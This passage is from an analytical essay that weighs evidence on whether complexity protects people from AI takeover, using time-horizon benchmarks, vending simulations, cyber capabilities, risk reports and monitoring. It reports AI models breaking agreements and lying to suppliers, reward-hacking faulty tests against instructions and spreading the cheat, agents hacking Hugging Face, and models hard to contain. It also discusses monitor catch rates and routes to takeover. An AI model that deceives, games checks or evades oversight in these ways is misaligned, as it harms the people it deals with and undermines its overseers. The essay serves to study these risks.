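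The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it averages their times. Counting them raises the AI's horizons by 28% to 47%, because people fail at long tasks too.

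The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. An AI that improved slightly could therefore jump from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

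METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed through bad luck at each step, as in the dead-end example, it would have succeeded about half the time at every task near its horizon. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the particular tasks rather than their length, and more attempts wouldn't have helped with the ones it always failed.

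A 50% success rate also isn't good enough for a plan that people will stop after one visible failure. METR doesn't estimate a horizon for 99% success, which would require many more tasks. But if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, an AI that finished 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. The GPT-5 results suggest constant risk is a crude assumption. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, so the 35-minute limit could grow quickly.

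AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider a single one useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that power comes from tools rather than intelligence, and Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

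These results fit Barak and Edelman's prediction better than the results on task length do. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems with automatic tests, but they have no such test for whether a research direction is promising. However, METR's staff could judge an evaluation's design fairly quickly, and developers could pay for judgements like theirs to use as training rewards. So part of the weakness may come from good feedback being expensive rather than arriving late, and more spending could fix that part.

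### Research inside OpenAI

AI companies give their own agents messier work than METR does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November, which showed uneven results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The Rundown AI adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that OpenAI's success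 charts leave out cases with uncertain outcomes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data refute forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's extrapolation from the chart gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

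Part of this huge gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam's longer horizons are estimates, converted from an index that merges many benchmarks. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Nobody has measured how often a person would have succeeded at the same tasks, and few researchers could do 80% of what their colleagues ask for at the first attempt.

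Task length alone also doesn't seem to explain the OpenAI figures. If an agent had an 80% chance of finishing a 12-minute task and the risk of failure per minute stayed constant, it would finish only about 4% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of roughly that length. The two numbers may define success differently, but success rates also differed by kind of work, at 79% for checking training runs and 25% for inference code. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length.

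### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers. The Decoder reports that they were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

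The best agent scored 2.5% on the index when Yue, Wang and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

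The best agent still does worse than the professional on most projects, although a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first either. The rise also weakens the idea that AI is useful only where a machine can check the answer, since people judge this work, and only after the agent has finished. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The client has already decided what to ask for and doesn't change the request halfway through, whereas most plans for gaining power would depend on people who change what they ask for along the way.

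### Proofs that took weeks

The longest successful AI projects so far have been in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had written a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor.

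For comparison, the mathematician Georges Gonthier and colleagues spent six years on a computer-checked proof of one part of the classification, the odd order theorem, finishing in 2012. They had to build much of the groundwork themselves, so the comparison slightly favors the AI, but the difference in speed is still enormous.

The agents could check their work constantly, because formalising a proof means rewriting each step in a language that a computer can verify. An agent that makes a mistake finds out almost immediately and can try again, so this is the 2,700-step version of the task rather than the 23-million-step version. The mathematicians who wrote the original proofs had already worked out the overall plan. Critics can therefore accept these results and keep their argument about delayed feedback, but they can't claim that length alone makes a project too much for AI. The results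 also support one part of Karnofsky's route to takeover, since dozens of agents divided up a huge project and fitted the pieces together.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests agents in a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices over months of simulated time. In the first version, from 2025, every model broke down in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date. One model tried to report its $2 daily fee to the FBI. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so the length of the task was probably not the only cause.

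Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. The best models have made only a small fraction of that.

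The two versions give opposite impressions of how AI compares with people. IntuitionLabs notes that leading models made thousands of dollars in the first version, against $844 for the human baseline, which came from one person. The $63,000 figure comes from designers who knew how their simulation worked, so it isn't a measurement of human performance. It shows that higher scores are possible, but not whether an ordinary shopkeeper would do better than the AI.

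A later test added competitors that adapt. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same busy San Francisco street for a simulated year, and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals and lied to suppliers.

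The agents weren't helpless against rivals that adapted. They negotiated, noticed opportunities and exploited one another. But all the competitors were AI systems, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have won. The evidence about takeover is also mixed. An AI that lies to its rivals for profit is worrying, but three AI systems that can't keep a price agreement would have trouble sustaining a conspiracy. Copies of a single model might cooperate better, especially if they weren't competing for money.

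Feedback in the simulations also arrives quickly, so an agent that sets a bad price sees its sales fall within simulated days. Andon Labs could easily delay that feedback by withholding the sales figures for a month or two, then measure how much the agents' profits fell. Comparing the agents with human players under the same conditions would test Barak and Edelman's prediction about delayed feedback almost directly.

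Tests in real shops have mostly examined whether AI can handle customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. People restocked the machines for a fee. Total sales, before costs, had passed $14,000. In Anthropic's office, an agent based on Claude lost money at first, partly because it gave discounts to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

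Customers could also adapt faster than the agent did. When the *Wall Street Journal* let a version of the same agent run a machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked it into giving away stock, including a PlayStation 5. In both failures, the agent didn't retain what it had learned or resist people who wanted free things. Chaos and distant horizons had little to do with either, since the agent could see the losses within days. Those systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may be much harder to fool.

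### Negotiating with six people at once

Unlike the vending tests, the board game Diplomacy has tested AI against people who adapt. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta entered a system called Cicero in 40 online games against 82 human players. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, about twice its opponents' 12.4%, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

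Cicero combined a language model with a planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. It made new predictions every turn, based on what everyone had actually done. This feedback control let it do well among six independent people without having to predict the whole game in advance. This is fairly strong evidence that having several adaptive opponents doesn't by itself remove AI's advantage.

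Real diplomacy is harder in other ways. Cicero's games lasted a few hours, the rules never changed, and everyone could see the whole board. Turns were also short, which favours a machine that can write to six people at once. Cicero had learned from thousands of earlier games, whereas a government facing a new kind of crisis may have only a few cases to learn from. The same reservation applies to Freeciv, a strategy game researchers have used to test AI forecasts.

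### Autonomous AI against people who use AI

Barak and Edelman mainly compare an AI acting alone with people who have AI help. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. METR and *RE-Bench* compare AI with people working without it, the vending contest sets AI systems against each other, and Cicero's opponents had to play without AI help.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on shorter tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped people who were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Most of the tasks were quick decisions with no opponent, such as spotting fake reviews, and the AI systems were much weaker than today's. But if the pattern also holds for long projects,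 human supervision will make performance worse once AI is better at those projects than people are.

OpenAI's figures suggest that long research tasks still needed people in autumn 2026, since someone had to step in for most of its agents' successes at tasks of four to eight hours. People also directed the teams of agents that formalised proofs. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful this way, with a person in charge of systems that do the short-term work. But only one researcher was needed to direct dozens of agents through the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People's share of the work is already very small when it is that easy to check.

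## Deployed systems: whether complexity protects people or weakens their control

People who raise complexity objections mostly treat complexity as the AI's problem, but proponents of the takeover argument reply that it is just as much a problem for the people trying to stop an AI. An attacker may need only one weak point and can exploit it without predicting how the whole system will behave, while defenders have to protect all of it. People who supervise AI are also trying to control a complex system, and its makers replace it with a new version every few months.

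Suppose a company has 500 servers, and its engineers have a 99% chance of fixing a newly discovered flaw on each one in time. They will miss at least one about 99.3% of the time, because 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. An attacker who finds that server doesn't need to predict anything about the company or the economy. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that nobody can fully control advanced AI and that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

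The attacker's advantage shrinks after the break-in, though. An intruder who wants more than one server has to take many further steps without raising an alarm, and the defenders need to detect only one of them. If each step carries a 10% chance of discovery, only about one intruder in eight gets through 20 steps unnoticed. Partial safety is also worth having. It is all people have had against nuclear war since the 1940s, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is much better than a 10% chance.

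### Accidents that nobody intends

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how people lose control of complex systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators don't expect and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear power station has both features. A university has many unexpected interactions, but they happen slowly enough for people to sort out, while a dam can fail very quickly, but in ways engineers understand.

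Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

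Each of these faults was fairly ordinary. Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would prevent such accidents, since each addition is another part that can fail or mislead operators, as the relief valve and its light had done. He also saw a dilemma for managers, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly linked parts require strict procedures and central command.

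Other researchers have replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control meet Perrow's conditions and have very few serious accidents, thanks to constant training and plenty of backup. Perrow's theory is hard to test against such cases because it predicts that accidents will inevitably happen, but not how often. It also explains only temporary losses of control. At Three Mile Island, the operators had restored stable cooling by the evening of the accident. An AI with goals of its own might take advantage of its operators' confusion, which a reactor can't do.

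### Software flaws in 2026

Software often meets both of Perrow's conditions. Programs interact in ways their programmers never intended, and huge numbers of computers run the same components. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives the example of Log4j, a component in which a flaw discovered in 2021 put millions of systems at risk overnight.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the public evidence. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

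The model's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But this may have been because people were searching much harder, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tested the model, noted that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Such combinations are the unexpected interactions Perrow described, but in this case someone is deliberately searching for them.

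Other impressive results came from tests under favourable conditions. *Against credulous AI hype* examines the claim that Mythos could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time. The test used an imitation of Firefox without critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that developers have since fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks by itself, but the testers had told it to attack and given it access to vulnerable networks.

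Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but their safety depends heavily on how quickly people fix the flaws the models find. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws AI identified at Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, although the rate fell as the company trained the model on its own systems. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that by April 2026, flaws were exploited an average of 12 hours after disclosure. That month, criminals broke into Canvas, an online teaching platform, through a known flaw, exposing 8,800 educational organisations to data theft. They used the same flaw again eight days later because nobody had fixed it, and an AI could exploit that kind of negligence without superhuman foresight.

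The biggest scare came in October, when security researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models in their audits reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word leaked early and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

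Five days without a disaster is mildly encouraging. AI helped the defenders find the flaws, and many site owners acted quickly. But the early leak could have turned out much worse, and the episode doesn't show what would have happened if an attacker had found the flaws first and kept quiet.

### Outages and driverless cars

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

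The services came back and flights resumed. Because the faults were separate, each organisation could repair its own systems while most of the economy carried on. This supports the critics' view that societies are resilient, but only weakly, because nobody was trying to keep the systems down. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) worry about a harder case, in which AI runs large parts of society and several critical systems fail at once.

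AI was indirectly connected to one of the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's failure to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Perrow expected this kind of accident, in which a safety measure causes a new failure.

Waymo's driverless cars show that a machine can cope well with disorder it can't predict. Nobody can forecast what every pedestrian and cyclist on a busy street will do in the next minute, but a car can keep watching and correcting its course. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

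Several of the same cars entered a freeway closed for construction, a mistake most drivers would find easy to avoid, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

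An AI that is excellent in ordinary situations but bad in strange ones would probably be bad at taking over, since an attempt would consist largely of strange situations. But people would have good reason to give it more and more of the ordinary work.

### Supervising systems that few people understand

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment (AI acting on goals its makers didn't intend). It also listed ways this could be wrong. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. At Three Mile Island, instruments misled the operators, but the reactor didn't behave differently during inspections.

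METR reviewed Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the catastrophic risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

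If limited capability is the main protection, the protection weakens as models improve, and supervisors may not notice when it is gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

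Supervisors also make simpler mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, mentions that Anthropic's automated filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier. Perrow would have compared the gap to the valves left closed at Three Mile Island.

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can…*, summarises the sources' claim that the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing. Staff were debating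 whether to keep future models internal, offer narrower products or stop training more powerful ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Anonymous accounts without measurements are weak evidence of what any particular model can do, but better evidence that many people close to these systems don't feel in control of them. That is a problem for critics who rely on institutions to keep AI in check. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also reports a recent, serious public incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He also writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

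METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have made them very robust. In artificial scenarios, monitoring caught more than 80% of bad behaviour. If a monitor has an 80% chance of catching each forbidden action, it will miss at least one of ten such actions about 89% of the time but will almost never miss all ten, so safety depends heavily on how people respond to the first alarm.

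### When one agent's cheating spreads

Catching one agent that cheats may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents did programming exercises that included a faulty automated test. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026), their instructions forbade them to exploit the fault, and they could report it instead. The table shows how many cheated in different experiments.

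| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, before any teammate had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| On a new problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
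| In the same networks, without one | 2% |

No agent had to plan the spread or understand the network, because each one only had to copy what it saw. In a less controlled case, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14% cheated anyway. Knowledge of a fault one agent had found in the grading system spread through the group in 27 minutes, but a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

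Vaid's results are from controlled exercises, and most of the experiments began with a cheat the researcher had planted. The models also differed a lot. Newsroom America notes that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, but warnings from honest agents limited it. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) lists Vaid's proposed safeguards, which include issuing such warnings before anyone accepts a cheat.

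In the experiments, one agent's misbehaviour made the others more likely to misbehave, which undermines the hope that many AI systems will automatically keep one another in check. But the agents copied a shortcut without sharing a goal, which is very different from conspiring to take over.

### Control that passes without a plan

People could lose control gradually without any AI breaking a rule or anyone deciding to put AI in charge. Suppose AI finds software flaws faster than a company's engineers can check the fixes. Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, so the company lets its AI install fixes without approval, and break-ins become rarer. With less to do, fewer engineers learn how the systems work. The AI rewrites more of the code, and other AI systems come to depend on it. Ten years later, taking the work back would mean running software that no employee understands, while competitors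 and criminals still use AI.

Limits on prediction don't protect people from a handover that nobody plans, and may make one more likely. If people can't predict the effects of each transfer, they can't tell which one will be too difficult to undo. And the harder a system is for people to understand, the stronger the case for letting a machine run it.

AI companies may be among the first places where people gradually hand over control to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. One of Calvin's complaints was that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei regarded this as ordinary business, and most steps in a gradual handover would probably look that way to the people taking them.

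Delegation alone isn't a takeover, however. Most people depend on electricity grids they couldn't run, but they haven't lost control of their country to the engineers. A company that can replace one AI system with a competitor's still has some control, even if nobody there could do the work. Delegation would become a takeover if people could no longer replace the AI systems running the important parts of society.

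### How institutions push back

Critics reply that institutions will adapt long before then. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people should control what AI can access, give an example from finance. In 2010, automated trading contributed to a stock-market crash that Whittlestone and Clarke describe as wiping out a trillion dollars in about 36 minutes. New rules afterwards included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These halts loosen the tight links that Perrow warned about and give people time to think. Because circuit breakers respond to price moves and don't have to predict the next crash, they show that defenders can use feedback control too.

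Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or future, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be careful, because a sepsis tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

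Power is also spread among many governments, companies and courts, so taking control of one organisation wouldn't give an AI control of the rest. California could restrict Waymo without anyone else's agreement. Developers can restrict access to their systems too. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find and fix flaws.

Each of these strengths has limits. Financial regulators introduced the new curbs after the crash, and people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it with enough power to change the rules. Whittlestone and Clarke point out that in a war between automated armies, no overarching authority could enforce a halt. Restrictions on access may also be brief. Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude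 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Dispersed power helps less if most of the organisations rely on copies of the same few models, as most websites rely on PHP.

### What the absence of a takeover shows

No AI has taken over so far. How much this counts against the takeover argument depends on how likely a takeover would have been by now if the argument were right. Suppose someone gives the argument a 50% chance of being right. If it implied a 20% chance of takeover by December 2026, seeing none by then should lower their confidence to about 44%. If it implied only a 1% chance, because AI systems haven't yet been capable enough, their confidence should fall only to 49.7%.

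Most proponents worry about systems more capable than today's, so the second calculation is closer to their view. METR's review supports the same conclusion. If the risk has been low mainly because capabilities were limited, a record without catastrophes is poor evidence that safeguards will work on stronger models. The record is evidence against the view that disaster would follow as soon as companies ran large numbers of capable agents. Companies now run them, and people have been able to contain and repair the failures so far.

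The lack of a major AI-driven cyberattack is similarly ambiguous. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* suggests that safeguards may be working, most break-ins may still be hidden, or criminals may be slow to change their methods. A takeover that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so people looking back will always find that they have survived so far, however large the risk was.

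Near misses are more useful evidence, as they are in aviation. METR analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour in its assessment of the four developers. If investigators repeated this every few months with similar access, they could see whether the incidents were becoming more serious and whether people were still catching them early.

A gradual handover would be harder to recognise, because it might have no single event to report. One way to detect it would be to check whether people still take decisions back from machines, and how much disruption this causes them. California could bar driverless cars from its freeways in November with little disruption, because nearly everyone there still knew how to drive.
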